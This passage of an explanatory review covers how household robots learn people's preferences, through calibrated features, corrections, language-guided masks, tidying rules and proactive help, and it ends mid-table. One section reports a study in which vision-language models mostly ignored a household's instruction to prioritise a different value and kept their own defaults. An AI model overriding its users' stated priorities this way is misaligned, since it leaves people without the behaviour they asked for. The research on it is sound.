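Multiplying the function by a weight w gives w − wh + whd. Only the last term depends on the route, so the weight on raw distance is in effect w × h. In this example, the robot would take the same routes if it left the feature alone and changed its weight. The navigation robot in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) adjusts weights in roughly this way. A language model turns people's comments into stored rules, and the system converts those rules and a description of the surroundings into numerical weights. Reshaping the feature is more flexible. For example,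 an owner may want the robot to stay outside a circle around the stove but not mind where it goes beyond that, which no single weight on distance can express. Reshaping is also more gradual than the approach in *Contextual Reliability* (2023), where different features are relevant in different contexts, because switching a feature on or off could handle a cold stove but not a lukewarm one.

The same reasoning applies to a chopping board. Let c be the share of residue the robot has removed, and let k be how hazardous the residue is, say 0.1 for bread and 1 for raw chicken. The reshaped value is 1 − k(1 − c). If brushing the board removes 70% of the residue, the value is 0.97 after bread and 0.7 after chicken. Washing off the rest would add 0.03 after bread and 0.3 after chicken. If the penalty for washing is 0.1 and the weight is 1, the robot brushes the board after bread and washes it after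 chicken, though its owner cares equally about hygiene both times. If someone in the house has coeliac disease, crumbs are much more hazardous, so k also has to depend on who will eat next.

### Comparing states on one feature

The robot learns the reshaped values from *contextual feature queries*. A person looks at two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from a laptop. For example, a robot holding an empty mug near the laptop does better on that feature than one holding a full mug there. If she were asked which state she preferred overall, her answer would also reflect the stove and everything else in view, and the robot would have to separate the laptop's effect from the others.

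Forsey-Smerek and colleagues fit the answers with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which φ′ is the reshaped value:

P(person picks s₁ over s₂) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / [exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))]

This is the noisily rational model for two options, with β = 1. At full heat, the example function gives 0.8 for the far position and 0.2 for the near one, so the person would pick the far one 65% of the time. With the stove off, both positions score 1, so the person would pick each one 50% of the time. Training adjusts a neural network until its probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible.

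The person can also answer that there is no difference. This counts as half a vote for each state, and the network fits it best by giving both states the same value. "No difference" is the only correct answer when the stove is off. If she had to choose, she would pick a state for some irrelevant reason, and the robot could learn a difference that doesn't exist. If the researchers threw such pairs away, the network would have no evidence about cold stoves and might treat them like hot ones. These answers also help the robot learn which measurements to ignore, such as the fullness of a mug when the question is about the stove. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave "no difference" answers ten times the weight of other answers when training the calibrated features.

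The robot then keeps the reshaped features fixed and asks the person a series of questions about which of two states she prefers overall. It learns from her answers how much weight she gives each feature. Another owner with the same view of hot stoves would only need to answer these last questions.

### Three simulated tasks and twelve people

In the simulated tests, a robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Each task had three features, which for the utensil were its distance from the stove, its distance from a person and whether it pointed at the person. The state was a list of 23 numbers, only two of which (stove heat and, for the utensil, sharpness) changed how much the features mattered.

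The baselines were networks trained only on overall preferences, for 1, 10, 25 or 50 different reward functions, so they had to learn the effects of heat or sharpness from those preferences. Every method first received 100 questions if circumstances affected one feature, or 300 if they affected all three. It then learned ten new reward functions from a few more questions about overall preferences, and the researchers measured how often it ranked two unseen states correctly.

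Calibrated features improved accuracy most in the block task when only stove distance depended on circumstances. After five further questions, they gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the best baseline. The paper's headline figure of up to 15% refers to this difference in percentage points. When circumstances affected all three features, the gain after five or ten questions was between 4 and 10 points.

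Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, excluding the initial 100 to 300 questions. If both their method and a baseline started with 100 questions, and then needed 5 and 50 more, the totals for a first owner would be 105 and 150. The tenfold saving applies to each new preference after the initial questions.

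The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features with fixed weights, so the claim about stable preferences was true of them by construction. The tests therefore cannot show whether it is true of real people, only how much a robot gains if it is. When circumstances affected only one feature, the researchers also assumed that the user could tell the robot which one.

Some of the learned features also failed in the case that motivates the method, because they did not show that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. The simulator drew the heat at random from a continuous range, so the stove was almost never exactly off, and the simulated people became much stricter as soon as there was any heat. More examples of cold stoves would probably help, but the robot first has to notice that they are missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, proposes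 a way for a robot to detect features that its teaching data left underspecified, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such gaps to direct people's attention when they compare options.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences in the utensil task, with 100 comparisons for stove distance and 100 for distance from a person. They looked at maps of what the robot had learned and rated them on a scale from 4 to 28. The original feature averaged 12.3. The average rose to 19.4 after 25 comparisons, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. The first 50 comparisons, which took about five minutes, produced nearly all of the improvement. However, the participants did not see a robot act on the maps or compare them with maps from a rival method.

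Before answering, each participant wrote down what they wanted. Seven of the twelve wanted the robot's hand further from the stove as it got hotter. The other five each wanted something different. For example, one wanted the hand at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on, another made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula, and a third only wanted the hand outside a fixed circle around the stove. Six participants wanted sharper utensils kept further from a person, and the other six described five variations. Participants had already read in the prompt that they would be teaching the effect of stove heat, which may have produced some of the agreement. The robot could start with the common rule but would need to adjust it for nearly half of these people.

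### Telling the robot what to ignore

Even 50 comparisons per feature is a lot to ask of a household, and people can often say in a few words what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines such instructions with demonstrations. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning.) Suppose a person guides the arm in a curve around a laptop while it carries a mug. She may want to keep the mug away from the laptop, keep it close to herself, or move it along a curved path. If she also says "Stay away from the laptop," the robot can tell which of these she meant.

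A large language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, then marks each measurement as relevant or irrelevant. These marks form the *mask*. During training, the program alters the irrelevant measurements one at a time with random noise, and penalises any change in the score:

penalty = sum over irrelevant measurements of |score after the change − score before it|

The program uses a penalty instead of deleting the measurements marked irrelevant, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh an error in the mask. If it deleted them, a single error would permanently remove something important.

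If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If her path swings away from the table, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the table".

Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with an earlier method that gives the reward model the instruction but no mask. Masked IRL was up to 15% better at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, it chose paths with 44.8% less regret than the earlier method. With perfect masks the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's errors eliminated about a quarter of the possible improvement.

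In a test with six preferences, each about a single object, the model clarified vague instructions correctly 76.4% of the time. With vague instructions, 53% of the measurements it marked as relevant were in fact relevant. Clarifying the instructions raised this to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. However, clarification lowered the share of relevant measurements that the mask kept from 91% to 88%. Dropping a relevant measurement is more worrying than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then pushes the robot to ignore something that matters.

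The state in these experiments included neither stove heat nor the fullness of the mug, so the robot could learn that the laptop mattered, but not that it mattered more when the mug was full. The masks also depend on the instruction. "Stay away from the stove" doesn't mention heat, and if the language model marked heat as irrelevant, the penalty would train the robot to treat hot and cold stoves alike. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, treats language more cautiously, as probabilistic evidence about which features matter, and combines it with people's physical corrections.

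### Whether the preference really stays the same

Testing whether a preference has stayed the same is harder than it looks. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) explain choices by the properties a person cares about in a given context and a fixed ranking of bundles of those properties. In one of their examples, William politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. When the basket contains a chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the biggest fruit. In their account, William's ranking is unchanged, but politeness has stopped being salient. Dietrich and List point out that the same choices also fit the description that the smell changed his preferences over fruit. They also show that any choices will fit a stable preference if the options are described finely enough, for example as "the banana in this basket at this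 moment".

So an owner's choices alone can't establish that her preference is stable unless someone first limits which facts count as circumstances. Asking her about a single feature is a sharper test. Suppose a pan catches fire and the fire blanket hangs behind the stove. The owner wants the robot to reach across the hot burner, even if that scorches its gripper. If someone asked her which position better respects stove distance, she would still pick the far one. Stove distance matters to the gripper as much as before, but she is now willing to sacrifice the gripper. The trade-off has changed, and a robot with fixed weights would get it wrong. The calibrated feature could compensate for the fixed weights only if she had answered the question about stove distance as if it were about what she wanted overall.

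Experience can also change what people want while the room stays the same. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over several weeks and could let it deal with passers-by for them. One participant rejected this at first, but later found the robot more effective at asking people to move. Others kept their opinions or lost confidence in the third week. A designer could add the number of sessions to the state as a circumstance, but that number would not predict whether or how the next user's opinion would change.

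There is some evidence that people reweight features as the claim suggests. Golowin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts*, had 29 people play a survival game in which they chose between foraging and waiting, sometimes with a predator present. In environments that favoured avoiding the riskier option, players relied less on the chance of finding food. The researchers could explain this as a change in weights, without assuming that players switched strategies. But the game gave everyone the same goal, to stay alive, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the goal is the player's own.

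### When the robot cannot see the circumstance

Calibrated features can depend only on facts in the robot's state. Suppose the robot can measure residue on the chopping board but doesn't know what the board was used for, and nine times in ten it was bread. After bread, the owner prefers a quick brush to a wash by 1 unit. After chicken, she prefers a wash by 20 units. If the robot must treat every board alike, washing is better by an average of 1.1 units (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1). But her comparisons record only which option she picked, and she picked brushing 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry learner therefore ranks brushing first, and more comparisons would only make it more certain of that ranking, so the robot brushes the chicken board too.

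Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this in general. They use *hidden context* to mean a fact that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data. When there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that each option beats the others. The Borda count doesn't depend on how much is at stake in each comparison. Learning from numerical scores by least squares would instead recover each option's average value, and so favour washing.

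The owner may not know whether the stove is hot either. A glass stovetop can look the same hot or cold, and she may keep the robot away because she is unsure. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that a learner can mistake such caution for a stronger dislike of the outcome itself. The robot might then take an overly long detour around a stove it knew was hot. In simulation, a learner that accounted for people's attitudes to risk recovered better reward functions.

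Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context by estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range for brushing would suggest that some important fact is missing, and the robot could wash every board to be safe. In a test on chatbot ratings that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion lay behind each rating. A wide range doesn't identify the missing fact, however, so a person may still have to tell the robot about the chicken. The missing fact may also be who answered. If two people teach the same robot and it doesn't record who gave each answer, it will learn one ranking from both, and the person who answers more questions will have more influence.

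## Tidying for people who disagree about what tidy means

A robot that has mixed up two people's answers can keep a separate record for each person, but it then has less evidence about each. For example, a new owner might show the robot where only ten of her several thousand things go.

Equally tidy people keep the same things in different places, so a robot can't work out where everything goes from common sense alone. One person folds shirts into a drawer, another stacks them on a shelf and a third hangs them in a closet. Earlier researchers had used other people's habits to decide where things should go. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) instead built a robot that tries to learn one person's system from a handful of examples.

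### Other people's shelves

*Robot, Organize My Shelves!* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many online recommendations. The robot looks for earlier users whose choices resemble the new owner's and guesses that she shares their other preferences.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can beat a majority vote. Of 100 earlier users, 42 keep their sugar next to the tea, so a robot that followed the majority would put a new owner's sugar somewhere else. But she has already put her honey next to the tea. Of the 40 earlier users who did the same, 30 also keep their sugar there. Judging by these similar users, there is a 75% chance that her sugar belongs next to the tea.

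The method needs a large amount of data on how other people arrange their shelves. Wu and colleagues object that such data can be expensive to gather, and that what a robot learns from a small dataset may not apply to new cases. The method is also of little help to an owner whose kitchen is unlike anyone else's.

In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) looked instead for places that most people would accept. They recruited 372 people online and showed them pairs of an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen. For each pair, people sorted the room's furniture into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might lie in an untidy one, and places where nobody would expect it. The survey covered 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room, and ten people judged each pair. The researchers used the answers to score simulated robots, which had to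 find misplaced objects and put them away without instructions.

Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If pairs of people give the same answer 60% of the time and chance would produce 40%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. By convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair agreement and those from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. About 90% of the Housekeep data showed fair to moderate agreement, even after the researchers kept only the eight most consistent of every ten answers. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicine and packaged food. They might have agreed even less without the instruction to assume that utensils were clean and packets unopened, since an opened jar often moves to the fridge.

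A place counted as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. A program with direct access to their answers could put every object in a correct place, but on average only about 65% of annotators agreed with each placement. Even a robot that tidied perfectly by majority vote would therefore leave roughly a third of people dissatisfied with a typical placement. The working robot did much worse than this program, placing 30% of objects correctly when it had trained on that kind of object and 23% when it had not.

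### From four garments to a rule

TidyBot replaces the other households with a large language model, which has learned from text how objects resemble each other. The owner first types in a few placements. In Wu and colleagues' main example, a yellow shirt and a pair of white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The program sets these out as lines of code and has the model complete the final line, a comment that summarises the others. The model writes that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet.

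The model then receives this rule and a list of new clothes. It assigns a white shirt and a beige shirt to the drawer, and black socks and navy socks to the closet. The owner never mentioned navy or beige, and the only socks she mentioned went in the drawer.

Having the model write down the rule first changes where it puts things. When the researchers had it place the new clothes directly from the four examples, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer, presumably because the white socks had gone there. That doesn't follow this owner's colour scheme, though many people would call it sensible.

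For a larger test, the researchers wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each had two to five storage places, with two examples and two new objects for each place.

| How the program chose a place | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model with no examples | 45.6% |
| Same place as the most similar example, according to WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words | 67.5% |
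| Language model working directly from the examples | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example, according to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 83.7% |
| Language model using its own rule | 91.2% |
| Language model using a rule written by a person | 97.5% |

The first row shows how poorly common sense did without any examples, but real households may be more predictable, since the researchers deliberately included many different ways of sorting. The last two rows show that most of TidyBot's remaining errors came from bad rules, since the same model made far fewer mistakes when a person wrote the rule. TidyBot also misplaced about one in twelve of the objects the owner had shown it, because it consulted only the rule. It could have avoided those errors by checking the list of examples first.

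Forty people then compared TidyBot's placements with those of the CLIP method, judging which better matched somebody else's examples. They preferred TidyBot's 47% of the time and CLIP's 19% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The study therefore tests whether the rule is a natural reading of the examples, not whether owners would be happy with the result at home.

On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The cameras found 92.5% of the objects, the image classifier put 95.5% of those in the right category, and the arm handled 96.2% successfully. These rates multiply to 85%, so all of the failures came from finding, classifying or handling objects, and the robot chose the right place whenever it had the right category.

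The colour rule also made the objects easier to recognise, because the classifier only had to distinguish light clothes from dark ones. The classifier was 95.5% accurate with the broad categories from the rules, but 70.7% accurate when it had to choose the object's exact name from a list of everything in the scene.

### When the examples fit several rules

Four garments are not enough to identify a rule. Perhaps the owner keeps her work clothes in the closet and everything else in the drawer, and her work shirts happen to be dark. That rule also fits all four examples, but it would put a beige work shirt in the closet.

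More rules become possible if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she puts one item in ten in the wrong place. Perhaps she keeps shirts in the closet and socks in the drawer, and misplaced the yellow shirt. The four placements have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, under the colour rule and 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07, under the shirts-and-socks rule. If the two rules started out equally likely, the colour rule is now nine times as likely as the other. But if the owner then puts a pair of black socks in the drawer, that placement is nine times as likely under the shirts-and-socks rule, and the odds are even again.

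TidyBot produces one sentence, without calculating any such odds, and applies it the same way whether the owner gave four examples or forty. But because the sentence is in plain English, an owner who reads that dark clothes go in the closet can easily spot the misunderstanding before the robot moves anything. The same mistake would be much harder to spot in a list of numerical weights.

Some of the model's summaries were unusable for simpler reasons. The most common failure was listing the example objects without finding a category for them, which gives the robot no guidance about new objects. An older version of the language model did this more often and placed only 75.7% of new objects correctly. Sometimes the model merged two places, so "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" both became "drawers". Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but no model can tell from four garments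 whether the owner was thinking of colour or of work.

### Learning from what people do anyway

Typing in examples takes effort, but a robot in the house could learn a lot by watching. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses observation to learn what a person wants help with, rather than where her things belong. The system compares the tasks she does herself with the tasks she asks the robot to do. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, lifting and remembering. A simple statistical model then learns which demands tend to lead her to ask for help.

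When someone makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", the robot lists possible tasks and scores each one for how relevant it is to the situation and how likely this person is to want help with it. It multiplies the two scores and suggests the tasks with the highest results. For example, taking detergent from a high shelf might score 0.6 for relevance and 0.8 for preference, while pressing the start button scores 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.48 and 0.27, so the robot offers to get the detergent.

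Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with videos of three scenarios that all ended with the same request about the laundry. When the user had been asking for help with things that were high up, the robot most often suggested taking a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer. When the earlier requests were about things on the floor, it most often suggested picking up a sock, and when they were about heavy objects, fetching the detergent. At least one of its top two suggestions suited both the person and the task in 9 of the 10 trials about reaching and in all 10 trials for each of the other scenarios. Without the preference score, neither suggestion met the user's particular need in 7 of the 10 trials about reaching and 6 of the 10 about lifting. Generating the suggestions took about a minute, which is slow for a small job like picking up a sock.

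The researchers built one clear pattern into each scenario, and nobody outside the team judged whether the suggestions were welcome. The method also assumes that a person doesn't want help with what she does herself. But often she may not have thought to ask, or may have had no robot nearby.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, go further and study robots that act without being asked. Their robot watches a household's routines, predicts what people will need and moves objects in advance. If it gets something wrong, it finds out from what they do next. Suppose it puts a cereal bowl on the counter when the user was going to eat at the dining table. She can accept this and have her cereal at the counter, undo it by putting the bowl back, or redirect it by carrying the bowl to the table.

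Researchers had usually tested such robots against recordings, in which people carry on as if the robot had done nothing. Patel and Chernova instead simulated three households over several weeks, using a language model to generate the user's response to each of the robot's actions. Two earlier systems had scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 on recordings, using a measure that penalises both wrong actions and missed opportunities. The same systems scored 0.22 and 0.002 when the simulated user responded to them.

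They also measured how much work the robot saved. If a user would normally move 100 objects, and the robot correctly moves 30 of them but makes 12 moves that she has to undo, it has saved a net 18 actions, or 18%. The second of the earlier systems scored −160%, because the simulated user had to undo so many moves that she did more than twice as much work as she would have without a robot. Patel and Chernova's own system saved 17.7%, although in another 11.7% of her usual actions the user had to collect the object from an unexpected place. Even a program given the user's future movements saved only 44.4%, because people often move several things in quick succession.

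Their system did better partly because it learned from rejection. After the user undid a move, it stopped repeating that move for a while. It also tracked how often she built on each kind of placement. But a person may build on a placement without liking it. If someone eats at the counter because her bowl is already there, the robot counts that as evidence that she wants it there tomorrow.

### Preferences that change after the robot has learned them

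A rule the robot has learned can become wrong as its owner's preferences change. If the owner no longer wanted shoes in the hall cupboard, TidyBot would keep putting them there until the owner gave it new examples. A robot that watches continuously can notice the change, but it has to decide how quickly to discount its older observations.

An owner might put her shoes in the cupboard every day for 30 days, then buy a rack and use it from then on. If the robot counts every day equally, it won't favour the rack until her 31st day of using it. If each day's evidence loses 10% of its weight every day, the robot will favour the rack after a week. But if a guest left boots by the door for a week and the robot didn't know whose they were, it would also come to favour leaving shoes by the door.

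Both of the 2026 systems favour recent evidence. PARAssist learns only from the past seven days, so it can adjust when a user's sore back heals, but a monthly chore will usually have dropped out of its records before it is next done. Patel and Chernova retrain their system every five days and adjust how strongly it favours new observations according to how well it explains them.

The robot also changes the room it learns from. If it keeps moving the shoes to the cupboard and then learns from where the shoes are, it can mistake its own habit for the owner's. To prevent this, Patel and Chernova tried discarding every move the owner rejected before retraining, but the net saving fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suspect that removing the robot's mistakes from its training history left it less prepared for their consequences. The simulated users adapted to the robot but never changed their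 underlying goals, so the tests show how a robot can cope with the disruption it causes, but not how it can cope with an owner whose goals change, for example after starting to work from home or having a baby.

### A written memory and a single basket

The household could also write its preferences down. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated household a memory, a text describing the residents' preferences, their routines and where they keep things. For the tidying task, this text includes where belongings go and how to sort the rubbish. The robot also receives a general request and can look around with its cameras, but nobody gives it a list of objects to move. In one example, it has to return a book, a cap, a remote control, a notebook, a wallet and a glasses case to their places, throw away a used cup and recycle a can. It should leave alone anything already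 in the right place.

The memory determines where things belong, but the robot still has to work out when it has finished. Its score is based on a list of tasks that it can't see, with partial credit for incomplete ones. It can lose some of that credit if it puts a wallet in the basket and then knocks it out.

Current systems do poorly at this. The best tidying score was 20.7 out of 100, from a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control the robot and improved its own tools over ten rounds. Robots that relied only on models trained to turn images and instructions into movements did much worse. The two examined in detail scored 0.7 and 1.6.

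Understanding the household's preferences seems to be the easier part. In a separate test, the robot read a description of what someone wanted and only had to touch the matching object, such as the one recyclable item on a table. The best system chose correctly 80% of the time. When the robot had to explore a home and work out which objects needed attention, the best system found only 37% of them. Mao and colleagues also identified problems in the coding agents' attempts at complete household jobs, and 82% of those problems involved movements that the robot couldn't make or didn't complete.

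The company Figure avoided questions of preference in its September 2026 tests of Helix 2.5, the AI system that controls its humanoid robot. Gulf News reports that the robot made beds, folded towels and put them away, and tidied living rooms in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to it. Tidying meant putting scattered objects, including toys, in a basket. The system completed 56% of whole tasks, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first been trained on Figure's data about human behaviour.

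That is an impressive result for a robot in an unfamiliar home, but TidyBot's tests measured a different ability, learning where a particular person keeps things. In those tests, the researchers had told the robot the position of every container. Helix had to cope with unfamiliar rooms and furniture, but Figure had decided in advance what tidy meant. A robot that put the toy train in the basket would have passed Figure's test even if the resident wanted the train left on its track.

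Helix 2.5 is not yet a commercial cleaning service. A company that sold one would have to decide whether every customer gets the same basket. The company could test a fixed standard before the robot entered anyone's home and state it in a contract, much as hospitals do with their cleaning standards. Customers would know what they were paying for, even if it wasn't quite what they wanted. Learning each customer's preferences would produce better results when it worked, but it would be harder to check, and the company and the customer would have to agree on whose preferences the robot should learn.

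### When people in the same house disagree

That last problem arises as soon as two people share a room. For example, a girl has built a castle out of plastic bricks on the living room rug. Her father wants the floor clear by bedtime, but she wants the castle left standing. A robot with a separate, perfectly accurate record of what each person wants would still have conflicting instructions for the same bricks.

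If the robot pools their records, the father's preference may prevail because he has handled the bricks more often. If it considers how much each of them minds, the daughter's may prevail. Hers does if people decide about their own belongings, but her father's does if parents have the final say. These are rules about whose preference counts, and the robot can't infer which one to use from a record of where the bricks went. With more examples, it would only learn more precisely what each person wants, which it already knows.

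Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, study how AI models choose when such considerations conflict. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's task and several things the robot could do next. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area and has brought an empty bin for the next load, but the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. In another, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could dry the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. Both are reasonable, so the test records which considerations a model favours without marking either choice wrong.

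In the study, ten vision-language models that roboticists use tended by default to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy and protecting sensitive information. This could easily matter during tidying, when a robot handles different people's letters, medicines and diaries.

A household could try to settle the disagreement by telling the robot which value to prioritize, an approach Han and colleagues also tested. When the instruction agreed with a model's default, the models chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, they did so only 13% to 25% of the time, while random guessing would have achieved about 20%. Misunderstanding the options explains only part of this drop, because even when a model had correctly identified which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction less than 30% of the time.

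Language models wrote the scenes and imagined how the people in them would react, so the study provides little evidence of what real families would want. Most of the models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of their data, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. With such training, a robot told to leave castles standing until morning would have a reasonable chance of obeying, but the family would first have to agree on that rule.

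## A robot carrying coffee that is told it has missed something

A robot can obey a rule about brick castles only if it has a way to measure what happens to them. If it has no feature for something its owner cares about, it may misunderstand her when she tries to correct it.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, on a path that passes over an open laptop. The owner takes hold of the arm and pushes it aside. She still wants her coffee, so the push is a *correction* rather than a new instruction. A correction is something a person says or does to show that the robot's behaviour or interpretation is wrong. The only feature this robot tracks is the mug's height above the table. Her push happened to lower the arm a little, so a robot that can only adjust its weights will infer that she wants the mug carried lower. On the next trip, it will carry the coffee over the laptop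 again, closer to the keyboard.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake, in which a person pushes a robot away from her body and the robot learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a range of possible weights, as in inverse reward design, doesn't prevent this, because the robot compares those weights only with each other and doesn't allow for the possibility that they are all wrong.

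### When no weights explain a push

Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't waste effort. If the owner had wanted the mug lower, pushing it straight down would have been easiest. Since she pushed mostly sideways, she probably wanted something else.

When the robot feels a push, it works out how the push would change the rest of its path, and how that would change each feature. It then calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and compares the two:

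β̂ = k / [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here ‖u‖² is the squared effort of her actual push, ‖u\*‖² is the squared effort of the smallest equivalent push, and k is the number of independent directions in which she could push. The designer had to choose β in the noisily rational model, but here the robot makes a new estimate of it from each correction. A low estimate means that the push makes little sense as an attempt to change any feature the robot knows.

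Suppose the owner can push in two directions, so k = 2, and she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 1 down. A push of 1 straight down would have lowered the mug just as much. Her squared effort was 17, which is 16 more than she needed, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If she had pushed 0.5 sideways and 1 down, her squared effort would have been 1.25, and β̂ would be 4.

The robot uses this estimate, along with the size of the change in the features, to calculate the probability p that the push was about something it can measure. To find out which estimates to expect, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded them pushing a real arm. The robot then updates its weights:

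new weights = old weights − α × p × (features of the pushed path − features of the old path)

The weights here are penalties, and α sets how fast the robot learns. If the push lowered the path by 2 units and α is 0.5, a robot that takes every push at face value (p = 1) raises its penalty on height by 1. With p = 0.1, it raises the penalty by only 0.1.

This keeps the robot from learning most of the false lesson, but it still knows nothing about the laptop. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what she meant, while one working on its own beside her could ignore the push and carry on. Carrying on is a poor choice when the robot is holding coffee above a laptop, because her push is its only sign of danger.

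### Explanations that fit by accident

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, it learned as well as one that treated every push as reliable. When it had no such feature, it ended up closer than the other robot to the behaviour they were trying to teach. Participants reported that it learned fewer wrong things, but they did not rate it higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, since the method only prevents wrong learning and doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

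The 2020 paper extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along the whole route. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop but not for distance from the person. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights when people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies.

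The results were worse from another starting position, where some of the routes that avoided the person also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot became confident that the people demonstrating these routes were protecting the laptop. Others took a shorter route past it, and the robot remained unsure what they wanted. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot became less confident that people were protecting the laptop. An owner who always stands in the same place might never give the robot a demonstration that reveals its mistake.

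Giving the robot more features in advance would fill some gaps but make the remaining ones harder to detect, because a robot with more features to combine is more likely to find weights that fit a correction by accident. Bobu and colleagues expect such a robot to need much more human input before it discovers that no single set of weights fits all of that input.

### Adding, generalising and masking

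The owner could also say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each remark. In the paper's main example, the robot has a feature for a wooden bowl but none for the laptop, and a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

FLEX first checks whether the existing features already cover the remark. They don't, so it *adds* the distance from the laptop as a feature and writes the code to calculate it. It then states the purpose behind the remark in a sentence or two and checks each feature against that purpose. Coffee would also ruin a phone, so FLEX *generalises* the laptop feature to cover anything electronic. Finally, it goes through the features and *masks*, or removes, those the robot doesn't need. The bowl has no bearing on the task,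 so FLEX removes the bowl feature.

FLEX adds the new feature first so that it can generalise that feature too. If it generalised first, the robot would have a feature for laptops only, until FLEX ran again. FLEX masks last because a feature can look irrelevant until it has been generalised. For example, if the robot already had a feature for a phone and someone made a remark about a laptop, masking first might remove the phone feature, when FLEX should have widened it to cover all electronics.

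FLEX uses remarks only to choose the features, and the robot still learns their weights from demonstrations. When a person says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX therefore loses the information about how much an existing feature should matter.

The same operations could handle a correction about cleaning. Suppose a robot mopping a playroom has features for dirt and for a rug that was wet last week. Its owner shouts "Not the chalk drawing!" The robot adds a feature for how much of the drawing it erases, generalises that feature to things people have made on purpose, and masks the rug feature because the rug is now dry. Inverse reward design could at best have made the robot unsure about the drawing. Here the robot learns from one remark to protect it, and the generalised feature would also protect a jigsaw or a brick castle.

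However, FLEX generalises using a list of each object's properties, so the result depends on what the list includes. If the list describes the drawing only as "chalk", the robot may also leave chalk dust on the floor. If the list describes it as "a drawing", the robot may also leave the crayon on the wallpaper, which the owner wants removed.

### Seven starting points

To test whether a robot needs all three operations, the researchers built seven scenarios on small grid maps. The maps showed either a kitchen with a hot stove and kettle or a landscape with lava and a swamp. In the kitchen, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the robot started with different features each time, so it needed different edits. The researchers scored the robot's path on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

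| Edits needed | Adding only | Masking only | One open-ended request to the language model | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
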